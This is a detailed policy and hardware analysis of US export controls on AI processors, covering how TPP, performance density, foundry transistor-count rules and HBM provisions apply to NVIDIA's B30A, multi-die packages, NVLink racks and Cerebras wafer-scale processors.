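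Density is also harder to check than TPP. Manufacturers advertise speed but don't always publish die area, and CSET could not calculate density for some of the chips it analysed because it could not find their areas. BIS suggested that exporters who lacked the figure authorise BIS to ask the manufacturer, and said it probably had the information already. That may work for NVIDIA's or AMD's products, but it is less reassuring for an unfamiliar design.

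BIS had asked for advice on limiting 3A090 more precisely to chips that could train large AI systems. The association proposed more discussion of separate technical parameters and an exemption for mass-market chips, but offered no formula to replace density. It also warned that controls on lower-performance products would give Chinese suppliers a bigger market and a reason to invest. Replying to a similar complaint in 2023, BIS had said that it shared concerns about putting US companies at a disadvantage and was trying to keep the controls focused.

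### Selling half of a two-die chip

A manufacturer with a two-die product can make a slower version by leaving out one die. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Develops China-Focused Blackwell AI Chip* (2025), Reuters reported in August 2025 that NVIDIA was developing such a chip for China, tentatively called the B30A. It would have one die and about half the computing power of the two-die B300.

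Adamson and colleagues analysed the reported design in October 2025. They expected it to have four of the B300's eight HBM stacks and estimated its TPP at 30,000. Half of the B300 figure from Del Sozzo and colleagues would be 28,000. Over about 800 square millimetres, these figures give a density of 35 to 37, the same as for the whole B300. The B30A's TPP would be about six times the 4,800 limit, and its density would keep it in .a even if NVIDIA disabled most of its computing units.

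Halving the chip would make it cheaper to buy but would not make computing power much more expensive. Adamson and colleagues cite reported prices of about $53,000 for a B300 and $22,500 for a B30A, so two B30As would cost less than one B300. They then compared the cost of whole training clusters with the same total speed and memory bandwidth:

- **Servers** would cost 1.1 times as much. They estimate $293,000 for a server with eight B30As and $530,000 for one with eight B300s, and the buyer would need twice as many of the cheaper servers.
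- **Networking** would cost twice as much, because they assume that its cost grows with the number of chips.
- **Energy** would cost about 0.8 times as much.

In a B300 cluster, these items make up 71%, 19% and 10% of the cost. The B30A cluster therefore costs 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24 times as much as the B300 cluster. The authors round the increase to 20% and argue that Chinese subsidies could easily cover it.

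The energy estimate is the weakest part. It comes from the difference in power use between H200 and H20 servers, but the H20 is a slowed-down chip, while the B30A would be half of a full-speed chip. If two B30As used as much power as one B300, the extra cost would be 26% instead of 24%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Adamson and colleagues also assume that both clusters would use about the same share of their peak speed, because their ratios of computing speed to memory bandwidth are similar. This leaves out the link between the two dies in a B300. With B30As, the traffic on that link would have to travel between packages. But in the earlier example of eight dies splitting each layer of a model, a single die needed only about a sixth more external bandwidth than a pair. NVLink can easily carry that, so the loss would probably be small if NVIDIA kept all the connections.

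The B30A would not qualify for case-by-case review under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) policy of January 2026, because its TPP is above 21,000. Its reported memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s would be low enough. NVIDIA could bring the TPP under the ceiling by disabling a little over a quarter of the die's computing power, and performance density would not be an obstacle. But a chip made only for China would still not qualify, because the chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the policy, and shipments to China and Macau can be at most half of those to US customers.

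## Dies made in one place and joined in another

Usually, one company designs an AI processor, a foundry such as TSMC makes the processor dies, a memory maker supplies the HBM, and a packaging firm joins the parts. TPP and performance density describe the finished package, which may not exist yet when the foundry ships the dies. The foundry may therefore have to rely on information from its customer to determine whether it needs a licence.

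### What the foundry doesn't know

A die's TPP can be lower than that of the package it ends up in, or higher if the manufacturer later reduces the chip's performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) described how a customer could obtain a product above the limits by ordering a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then hiring a separate packaging firm to build it into that product. A foundry that also does the packaging knows more about the final product, but its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and BIS considers it difficult to judge a chip's performance from one anyway.

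The best-known case involves Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC made dies for Sophgo, and a matching die turned up in an Ascend AI processor from Huawei, another Chinese company. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei with such chips. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. A newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies in one package. A foundry that supplies dies for a product like this doesn't see the second die or the memory beside it.

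### The 2023 warning sign

In October 2023, BIS told foundries that a product was very likely to need a licence if it would have more than 50 billion transistors as well as HBM, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. A foundry that saw this warning sign had to investigate. If it still had doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

The warning sign applied to computers and electronic assemblies as well as to integrated circuits. A board with three packages of 20 billion transistors each would exceed its transistor threshold, even though no single package did. But a foundry that only made the dies might not know about the board.

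BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090, and the warning sign did not help foundries identify those chips.

### The 2025 presumption

In January 2025, BIS began requiring foundries and packaging firms to presume that any advanced logic chip they ship falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. A chip counts as advanced if it has non-planar transistors or is made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or below. The presumption doesn't apply to other exporters.

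The original rule gave foundries and packaging firms three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **A trusted designer states the chip's performance.** A datasheet with a TPP and performance density outside 3A090.a is enough if the designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS initially approved 33 designers, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS.
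- **The foundry packages the chip and counts the transistors.** It must do the packaging outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirm that the finished package is below a set number of transistors.
- **An approved packaging firm counts the transistors.** BIS initially listed 24 such firms, among them Amkor, ASE and Samsung.

A statement from the end user or anyone else in the transaction is not enough.

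The limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's February 2025 text depend on the year and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Export completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| In 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| In 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit given, so below 30 billion |
| In 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

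The text sets the limit at 35 billion only "in 2027", so the limit falls in 2028 and rises again a year later, which BIS probably did not intend. The same note has a more obvious slip in a paragraph that requires companies to presume a chip is controlled if its count is *below* 30 billion, the opposite of what the rest of the rule requires. BIS wrote "exceeding" in its explanation of the January version.

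### How to count transistors

The test uses the "aggregated approximated transistor count" of the final package, which is the sum of the counts for all the advanced logic dies in it, so HBM and planar chiplets add nothing. This defines what counts as one chip more clearly than 3A090 does. Two dies of 18 billion transistors each pass in separate packages but fail in a single package, where the count is 36 billion.

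A company can estimate the number of transistors on each die in two ways. The simpler way is to multiply the die's area by the highest number of transistors per square millimetre that the production process allows. This can greatly overstate the real number, because designers don't pack every part of a die that tightly. The other way is to use standard software to estimate the number from the design file.

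Suppose a process allows 150 million transistors per square millimetre, and a 250-square-millimetre die contains 25 billion. The first method gives 37.5 billion, too many for a package to pass, while the second gives about 25 billion, which is low enough. A foundry whose contract bars it from seeing the design file can use only the first method.

BIS chose the production process and the transistor count because companies can check them. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can determine the count with the packaging firm. Neither company has to analyze how the circuits behave or trust the designer's figures for speed. The transistor count is also somewhat related to performance, since a processor needs more transistors to do more multiplications at once.

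The relation is loose, however. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. NVIDIA's recent products suggest otherwise. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and, assuming the standard Hopper die, 80 billion transistors, or about 198 TPP per billion. The B300 has a TPP of 56,000 and 208 billion transistors, or about 269 per billion. If smaller chips of the same designs kept these ratios, they would have these TPPs:

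| Transistors | TPP at the H200's ratio | TPP at the B300's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1,980 | 2,690 |
| 30 billion | 5,940 | 8,080 |
| 50 billion | 9,900 | 13,460 |

All six would be in 3A090.a. Those with 10 billion transistors have a TPP below 4,800, but their performance density would be about 19 or 35, far above the 5.92 that puts a chip of that speed in the strictest tier. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because a small chip has to use a larger share of its silicon for links and memory controllers. Still, the performance density of the 30-billion-transistor chip based on the H200 would have to drop by more than two-thirds to take it out of 3A090.a.

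The transistor count can also be too strict. NVIDIA's H20 apparently has the same die as the H200, with about 80 billion transistors, but its TPP of about 2,370 keeps it outside 3A090. NVIDIA can show this with a datasheet because it is an approved designer. A small company with a similar chip would first have to become an approved or authorized designer. Otherwise, its foundry would have to treat the chip as controlled.

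Passing the count only removes the presumption that a chip exceeds the limits. A chip that does exceed them still needs a licence, although a foundry that relies on the count might never find out that it does. A buyer could also spread the transistors over more packages. Eight packages with 26 billion transistors each have as many in total as one B300, and each package passes.

### Memory that is already in the package

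The same question arises for makers of HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers HBM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. All HBM then in production exceeded that figure. BIS was concerned that China's own AI processors depended on imported HBM, because a processor can't reach its full speed without fast memory.

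Whether 3A090.c covers a stack of HBM depends on what else is in its package. It does not cover a package that contains both HBM and logic if the package's "dominant function" is processing, but it does cover HBM fixed to a logic die that only controls the memory and connects it to other chips. If it didn't, a memory maker could get around the rule by adding a simple control die.

BIS reasoned that once HBM is inside a processor, the controls on the processor are sufficient. That is true of an H200, which needs a licence because of its speed. It is less convincing for a package with a TPP of 1,500 and several stacks of HBM. The processor is too slow for 3A090.a or 3A090.b, and 3A090.c does not cover its memory, so the package can go to China without a licence under any part of 3A090, while the same stacks sold separately could not. This helps a Chinese company that can use many slow processors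 with fast memory. It might also help one that could detach the stacks without damaging them and use them in a faster chip. The "dominant function" condition would probably exclude a package with a minimal processor and a great deal of memory, but BIS set no numerical threshold for it.

BIS's measure of memory leaves another gap. For memory in its own package, BIS divides the bandwidth by the package's area, so a larger package lowers the figure. A processor's performance density doesn't depend on package size. Each of the eight memory stacks in a Blackwell package provides about 1,000 GB/s. If a company sold one stack alone in a package of 500 square millimetres, it would have exactly 2 GB/s per square millimetre, and 3A090.c covers only memory above that figure. The buyer would then have to remove the stack from the package or accept a very bulky product.

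Some memory crosses a border only so that a packaging firm can join it to a processor. BIS therefore created a licence exception for HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. US and allied companies can send this memory to a packaging site in China if a US or allied company owns and runs the site. They must track how much memory they send and how much comes back, and resolve any discrepancy or report it to BIS.

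HBM inside a processor package still matters for two other rules. It disqualifies the package from the higher transistor limits in 2027 and 2029. Its bandwidth counts towards the 6,500 GB/s ceiling that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set for case-by-case review of sales to China.

| Situation | How HBM counts |
|---|---|
| Sold as a separate stack | Controlled under 3A090.c |
| Fixed to a die that only controls the memory | Controlled under 3A090.c |
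| In a package that mainly does processing | Outside 3A090.c, with no effect on TPP or performance density |
| Transistor count of that package | Adds no transistors but keeps the limit at 30 billion |
| Application to sell that package to China | Bandwidth counts towards the 6,500 GB/s ceiling |

### Industry's objections

In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) pointed out that a foundry relying on a packaging firm's transistor count needed the firm's statement before shipping the dies. The package did not exist at that point, so the firm could describe only the planned design. The association wanted BIS to drop the requirement for this statement when the dies were going to an approved packaging firm. That change would be sensible if the firm still had to count the transistors before it shipped the finished chip, because otherwise nobody would confirm the number.

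The association also objected to the burden on products that could hardly matter for AI. To share costs, several customers often put their prototypes on one wafer, usually with a few hundred dies per design. The association argued that these dies were unlikely to end up in a more powerful chip because each had a fixed number of transistors. But a packaging firm can join several dies without changing any of them, which is the risk BIS had described. As a fallback, the association proposed exempting up to 600 loose dies, or 10 wafers, per customer on each production run. The small quantities are a better argument, since even 600 dies with a TPP of 1,500 each would together match only about 16 B300s, though a customer with many shell companies could order more.

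The association also proposed exempting all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. But a 10-billion-transistor chip as efficient as an H200 would fall under 3A090.a, as the table above shows, and buyers can combine small chips. The association seems to have seen this problem, because it offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, and it gave a die-to-die connection as an example of such a capability.

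Foundries also add "dummy" transistors, whose only purpose is to keep the surface of the die even during production. The association asked BIS to leave them out of the count. Under the technical note, companies that use the design file must estimate "both active and passive" transistors, which could well include dummies. The simpler method uses only the area and the production process, so dummies don't affect the result.

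BIS estimated 375 more licence applications a year, as well as 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That looks low for a process that can involve checking who owns a customer and whether its orders make sense for its business, although many of the submissions may be routine.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date when authorized designers lose their automatic status from April 2026 to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer keeps its authorized status only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days from the date of its application. A designer that applies on that last day would be covered until 29 June 2027.

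Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global (2026) that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. Others took it as a sign that BIS had fallen behind. Because of the delay, a designer can lose its status while its application is pending, and its foundry would then have to use a transistor count or apply for a licence.

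The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the use of transistor counts. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, reports that foundries can no longer rely on these counts if the designer or its ultimate parent company is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or if the designer is from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In these cases, the foundry has to rely on a statement from an approved or authorized designer or treat the chip as controlled. According to the article, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies in South-East Asia from dividing an AI processor into pieces below the transistor limit and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. It also reports concern about lost business for Samsung's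 foundry and for Korean packaging firms, six of which are on the approved list.

For these designers, it no longer matters how many transistors a chip has or how many dies share the package. A company with headquarters in China can't become an approved or authorized designer. Until November, it could order a small advanced chip without a licence if the foundry or an approved packaging firm counted the transistors and the company was not on the Entity List, a US list of companies that face extra licence requirements. Now the foundry has to treat even a modest phone processor from such a company as an AI chip. This closes the loophole for processors split into separate dies, but it also covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI. Designers elsewhere can still rely on the transistor count, so a shell company outside the listed countries could try splitting up a processor if it hid its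 Chinese parent.

The November rule also changed which destinations require a licence when a foundry can't overcome the presumption. In January 2025, a provision in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing, required a licence for every destination. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that plan, and it has now formally removed the worldwide requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, destination-based licence requirements now cover three groups of countries of concern and the five newly added countries, but companies headquartered in the US are exempt in those five. A Taiwanese foundry that sends uncleared dies to a Malaysian-owned packaging firm in Malaysia therefore appears to need a licence. It may not need one to send them to a packaging firm in Taiwan, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

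BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

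## Racks and wafers that work as one processor

TPP, performance density and the foundries' transistor counts all cover only what is inside one package, or on one circuit board if CSET is right. Some AI hardware works as one processor on a much larger scale. In NVIDIA's racks, 72 packages can read one another's memory. The US company Cerebras sells processors that each fill a whole wafer.

### How 72 packages share memory

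Every GPU in an NVLink domain has its own range of memory addresses, and a program on one GPU can request data from another GPU's addresses without a CPU copying the data first. The request travels over NVLink to a switch, which forwards it to the package that holds the data, and the data returns the same way.

In the Blackwell rack, each of a package's 18 NVLink connections goes to a different switch chip, and each switch chip connects to all 72 packages. Data sent between any two packages therefore passes through only one switch. A package can use its full bandwidth of 900 GB/s in each direction to communicate with one other package, or divide it among the other 71.

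Lenovo lists 20.7 TB of HBM across the 72 packages in the Blackwell Ultra rack it sells. Each GPU can reach all of this memory, but it reads its own HBM at 8 TB/s and the other GPUs' HBM at no more than 900 GB/s, about a ninth of that speed.

Rubin's NVLink is twice as fast as Blackwell's, which gives the rack about 260 TB/s counting both directions, but Rubin's memory bandwidth grew even more. A Rubin GPU reads its own memory at 22 TB/s and the rest of the rack's at 1.8 TB/s, about twelve times slower. The package boundary therefore makes more difference to memory speed in Rubin than it did in Blackwell.

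### Smaller and larger domains

According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA sells Rubin in two main forms, a 72-GPU rack and the HGX Rubin NVL8, which connects eight GPUs for use in an ordinary server. A limit on each package's speed or bandwidth applies equally to both, because they use the same packages. The difference matters to a developer who spreads a model's experts over 64 dies. All 64 fit inside the rack's NVLink domain, but the eight-GPU version has only 16 dies, so most of the traffic would have to use the slower data-centre network.

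Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend 910C processors and 192 CPUs through a network that Huawei calls the Unified Bus. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the processors communicate directly with one another across the whole system, so tensor-parallel and expert-parallel groups can extend beyond a single server.

| System | Packages | Processor dies | Racks |
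|---|---|---|---|
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | 16 | Part of one |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 144 | 1 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 768 | 16 |

A rule that treated each rack as one unit would divide CloudMatrix384 into 16 units, even though its processors work together directly. In NVIDIA's current design, each scale-up domain is one rack, but that could change.

### What still separates a rack from a chip

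Linked packages also differ from a single chip in delay, which bandwidth figures don't measure. A model with 126 layers, each split across several packages, needs two exchanges between packages per layer, or 252 in a row for every token it writes. If each exchange takes at least 1 microsecond (a round figure for illustration), each token takes at least 252 microseconds, which limits the model to about 4,000 tokens per second for any one user, however much bandwidth the links have. Delay matters much less in training, where many thousands of tokens share each exchange.

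Moving a bit also takes more energy when it leaves the package. Suppose, again in round figures, that it takes 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) between dies in one package and 5 picojoules between packages. Blackwell's 10 TB/s die-to-die link would then use 40 watts at full speed, and an equally fast link between two packages would use 400 watts. At the same 5 picojoules per bit, the actual NVLink connections of all 72 packages would together use about 5 kilowatts.

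Larger systems fail more often because they have more parts that can break. If each package works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all 72 packages in a rack work at once 93% of the time. For 384 packages, this falls to 68%. But a technician can replace a faulty tray in a rack, while a fault in one die can mean replacing the whole package.

CUDA presents the two dies of a Blackwell Ultra package as one accelerator but the rack as 72, so developers or the software libraries they use have to decide which part of the model goes on each accelerator. Shared memory makes this easier, but a program that ignored the ninefold difference in memory speed would run badly.

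### NVL72 or NVL144

NVIDIA has changed what it counts as one GPU. The 72 in "NVL72" is the number of packages in a Blackwell rack. In March 2025, NVIDIA announced that from Rubin onwards it would count dies instead. HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA's Vera Rubin AI Superchip* explained that a Rubin rack would therefore be called an NVL144, although it had the same number of packages as the NVL72.

By early 2026, NVIDIA had gone back to counting packages. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) attributes this to a wish to stay close to the earlier names. NVIDIA now sells the rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72 and says it is in full production.

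The label "NVL144" is ambiguous in another way. NVIDIA had also announced a larger rack, the NVL576, with 144 packages of four dies each. If NVIDIA counted packages, this rack would also be an NVL144, with four times as many dies as the original NVL144.

Under a rule that allowed a buyer 144 GPUs and let the maker define a GPU, NVIDIA's decision would have doubled the buyer's allowance from one rack to two. NVIDIA had commercial reasons for both names, and neither is wrong. But a regulator who wants a stable limit has to define the unit independently of the product name.

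### A processor that fills a wafer

Cerebras's third-generation processor, the WSE-3, has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, four trillion transistors, 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, according to the company's stock-market prospectus (Cerebras, 2026). The memory is SRAM on the wafer, with a total bandwidth of 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second. TSMC makes the wafers on a 5-nanometre process.

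A lithography tool can't print a wafer-sized processor all at once. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) explain in *Cerebras* that TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times, in a 12 by 7 grid. Each copy covers about 550 square millimetres. Other manufacturers leave narrow gaps between the copies, where a saw will later cut the wafer into dies. Cerebras runs wires across the gaps and leaves the wafer whole.

Every wafer has defects, so Cerebras puts about 970,000 small cores on each one and uses 900,000. The upper layers of wiring vary by batch to bypass faulty cores. Xie and colleagues estimate that nearly every wafer is good enough to sell.

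*Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) reports that each core has 48 kilobytes of memory and sends 32-bit messages to its four nearest neighbours. It gives the total bandwidth between cores as 215 petabytes per second (PB/s), but the prospectus gives 214 peta*bits* per second, or about 27 PB/s. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports 53 PB/s for a newer version that runs at twice the clock speed.

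The wafer's connections to the outside are far slower. Its twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet ports carry a total of 150 GB/s each way. The traffic between neighbouring copies of the printed pattern is a better comparison than the internal figure of 27 PB/s, which exaggerates the difference because it adds up a huge number of very short hops. Each copy has about 10,700 cores, so roughly 400 of the links between cores cross its border. At about 7.4 GB/s per link, one copy can exchange about 3 TB/s with its neighbours, while the whole wafer can exchange only 0.3 TB/s with the outside, counting both directions.

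The ports are slow because of how TSMC prints the wafer. All 84 copies have to be identical so that the wires on each one's edge line up with its neighbour's. To add more input and output circuits at the edge of the wafer, Cerebras would have to put them in every copy, including those in the middle, where they would be useless and block traffic between cores. Xie and colleagues calculate that the wafer has 0.17 GB/s of external bandwidth per millimetre of edge, about 130 times less than NVIDIA's chips.

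The problem gets worse as processors grow. A square chip with four times the area can hold four times as many cores, but its edge is only twice as long. External bandwidth per core therefore falls by half, unless the designer can fit more bandwidth into each millimetre of edge.

In August 2026, Cerebras announced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that its processor, the WSE-3 Turbo, is the same silicon as the WSE-3 at twice the clock speed. Computing speed, memory bandwidth and external bandwidth all double, but each wafer's memory capacity stays at 44 gigabytes.

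### The speed and density of a wafer

Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops, or 125,000 trillion operations per second, for the WSE-3. TPP counts only dense operations, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this figure is for sparse 16-bit numbers and that Cerebras has published no dense figure.

Outside estimates of the WSE-3's dense speed differ. Xie and colleagues believe that Cerebras assumed an eightfold gain from skipping zeros, which makes the dense speed 15.6 petaflops. xpu.pub (2024) and The Next Platform put the gain at tenfold, which makes it 12.5 petaflops. The eightfold estimate seems better, because Xie and colleagues distinguish the WSE-3 from the previous generation, for which Cerebras used a factor of ten.

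At 15.6 petaflops, the WSE-3 has a TPP of about 15,625 × 16 = 250,000. If the Turbo version has the same ratio of sparse to dense speed, the results are:

| | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised sparse speed | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops |
| Estimated dense speed, 16 bits | 15.6 petaflops | 31.3 petaflops |
| TPP | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Performance density | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| External bandwidth, each way | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |

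With the tenfold estimate, the WSE-3 would have a TPP of 200,000 and a density of 4.3. Either way, its TPP is more than 40 times the 4,800 threshold for 3A090.a, so its density makes no difference to its status.

The WSE-3's performance density is slightly below the A100's, and below the 5.92 that BIS uses for slower chips in the strictest tier. About half of the wafer is memory, which counts towards the area.

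The choice of unit does affect TPP. If each of the 84 printed copies counted as a separate circuit, each would have a TPP of about 2,980, which would put it in 3A090.b, the less strict tier. (At the Turbo's speed, each would have about 5,950 and fall under 3A090.a.)

US law offers little support for dividing the wafer in this way. Cerebras never cuts the wafer, and the wafer's parts work together as one processor, so it fits the definition of a monolithic integrated circuit better than an ordinary uncut wafer does. By the same reasoning, it is also a single die. The legal question of what counts as one chip is therefore easier to answer for this processor than for eight ordinary packages on a circuit board.

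### The wafer and the 600 GB/s test

The WSE-3's Ethernet ports total 300 GB/s counting both directions, half of what a circuit needed to fall under the October 2022 version of 3A090. On these figures, the WSE-3, the most powerful processor on the market, would have been outside the entry without Cerebras having to remove any links, although an A100 with about a fiftieth of its computing speed was covered.

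This result depends on where the wafer ends. Xie and colleagues explain that the wafer uses Cerebras's own type of connection, and that separate programmable chips beside it convert the signals to Ethernet and PCIe. Under the 2022 wording, only the links between the wafer and these chips counted. If those links are faster than the Ethernet ports, the wafer's true total is above 300 GB/s.

ServeTheHome gives the WSE-3 Turbo's external bandwidth as 2.4 terabits per second, which is 300 GB/s. If that is the speed in one direction, as is usual for network ports, the total for both directions is 600 GB/s, which would have been just enough to meet the test. If 300 GB/s is already the total, the wafer would have had half the bandwidth needed to meet it.

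BIS removed the bandwidth condition in 2023, so the wafer's slow ports no longer help it avoid the controls. This is consistent with Cerebras's prospectus, in which the company says that its products are subject to US export controls and generally need a licence for certain countries. It refers in particular to the October 2023 rule, which covered "certain components of our products". The main component is presumably the wafer, which would fall under 3A090.a. The complete system would then fall under 4A090.a or a related ".z" paragraph.

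The controls have affected Cerebras's main early customer, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 provided 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses* (2024). Cerebras reported then that it had a licence to send G42 its CS-2, the system with the previous wafer. By May 2026, it also had licences for the CS-3, which contains the WSE-3, and for the future CS-4. These licences require Cerebras and its customer to take strict security measures against diversion.

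The January 2026 policy on sales to China would not help Cerebras, because the WSE-3's TPP of 250,000 is about twelve times the policy's limit of 21,000. But the policy's other limit, 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth, has a gap, because it applies only to DRAM and the WSE-3 uses SRAM. A hypothetical chip made from seven of the wafer's 84 printed copies would have a TPP of about 20,800, just under the limit. Its memory bandwidth would be 1,750 TB/s, about 270 times the bandwidth limit, but the limit would not apply. The chip would hold only 3.7 gigabytes, so a buyer would need many of them to run a large model. It would also have to meet the policy's other conditions, such as previous sale in the United States.

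### Models that don't fit on the wafer

A wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory can hold only about 22 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Cerebras has two ways to run larger models.

For training, the Cerebras wafer-scale system keeps the model in external memory servers called MemoryX. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how MemoryX sends the wafer the weights of one layer at a time. The wafer does that layer's calculations and sends the gradients back, and MemoryX updates the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives the maximum external memory as 1.2 petabytes, enough for models of up to 24 trillion parameters.

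The wafer can use each weight for many tokens before it needs the next one, which reduces the bandwidth it needs. In the forward pass, a weight takes up 2 bytes and is used in two operations per token, so each token requires one operation per byte of weights. To do 15.6 × 10^15 operations per second while receiving 150 × 10^9 bytes per second, the wafer needs to process about 104,000 tokens with each set of weights. The backward pass requires twice as many operations per weight for each token, so half as many tokens are enough.

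Matching the peak speed of the 16,384 GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 run would take about 1,050 wafers. With 16.8 million tokens per batch, each wafer would get about 16,000 tokens, too few to keep it busy. At 150 GB/s per wafer, the ports would limit the wafers to about 23% of their peak speed, averaged over the forward and backward passes. Meta's GPUs achieved 40%, so the run would lose less than half its speed. This estimate assumes that equipment outside the wafers copies the weights to all of them and adds up the gradients. It ignores any activations that a wafer might have to send out for lack of memory.

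Answering users' questions is different, because the model generates one token at a time for each user. Sending all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model through the ports would take nearly a second per token. Cerebras therefore keeps the weights on several wafers and uses pipeline parallelism between them. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras divides Llama 3 70B among four wafers, which send each other only activations. The model's hidden width is 8,192, so the activations for each token take up 16 kilobytes. At the 2,457 tokens per second given in Cerebras's prospectus, one user's traffic between two wafers is only about 40 megabytes per second.

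In effect, Cerebras's customers already work under a bandwidth cap, set by geometry rather than by a regulator, and they lose some flexibility because of it. Direct links between the CS-4's wafers have a delay of about 2 microseconds, so splitting each layer of a 126-layer model between wafers would limit it to about 2,000 tokens per second. Xie and colleagues consider the delay too long and the bandwidth too low even for spreading experts over several wafers, which leaves pipelines as the only workable method. They estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs at least 20 wafers to handle its longest inputs and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once.

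Even so, OpenAI has committed to buying 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity. A unit with enough computing power and memory inside it therefore still has many valuable uses under a cap on external bandwidth.

### Wafers rebuilt from tested dies

A manufacturer can also cut up a wafer, test the dies, and attach the good ones to a new wafer-sized base with fine wiring. It can discard the faulty dies, so it doesn't need spare cores to get around every defect. Tesla used this approach for Dojo, its former AI training computer, and put 25 processor dies on each base.

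The dies on a rebuilt wafer also don't have to be identical. A designer could place processor dies in the middle and dies with fast external links around the edge, which Cerebras can't do on a single printed wafer. Such a wafer could therefore have much more external bandwidth than a WSE-3, perhaps with similar computing speed.

Legally, such a product seems to be a larger version of an ordinary two-die package, so it would be a multichip circuit and all its dies would count towards its TPP. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) places NVIDIA's two-die B200 and wafer-scale processors in the same tradition of joining dies. In hardware terms, there is no obvious number of dies at which a package stops being a chip.

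### Four boundaries for a rack and a wafer

The table compares a rack of B300 GPUs with a CS-4. All bandwidths are totals for both directions, and the CS-4 figures assume that its advertised external bandwidth is for one direction.

| Unit | B300 rack: inside the unit | B300 rack: crossing the boundary | CS-4: inside the unit | CS-4: crossing the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | TPP 28,000 | 10 TB/s to the other die, plus memory and NVLink traffic | One wafer, TPP 500,000 | 0.6 TB/s |
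| Package | Two dies and their HBM, TPP 56,000 | 1.8 TB/s of NVLink | The same wafer | 0.6 TB/s |
| Scale-up domain | 72 packages and their switches, TPP about 4 million | About 14 TB/s of data-centre network | Three wafers, TPP 1.5 million | Up to 1.8 TB/s |
| Product as sold | The rack, with its CPUs | The same network ports | The rack | The same ports |

(The 14 TB/s assumes one 800-gigabit network port per GPU.)

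For NVIDIA's rack, TPP rises a lot as the unit counted grows from die to package to scale-up domain. For the CS-4, the die and the package are the same, and this smallest unit holds most of the computing power. A limit on TPP per die would therefore treat the CS-4's wafer as eighteen times as powerful as a B300 die. A limit per scale-up domain would instead rank the NVIDIA rack higher, because it has more than two and a half times the CS-4's TPP.

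Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) puts the boundary at the rack, and ServeTheHome also describes the three wafers as a single scale-up domain. The bandwidth figures support this view less strongly than they support the same view of NVIDIA's rack. A CS-4 wafer has 0.6 TB/s of bandwidth to everything outside it, a third of what a single B300 package has, though the wafer has about nine times the computing power. If the boundary belongs where bandwidth drops most, it should go around each wafer.

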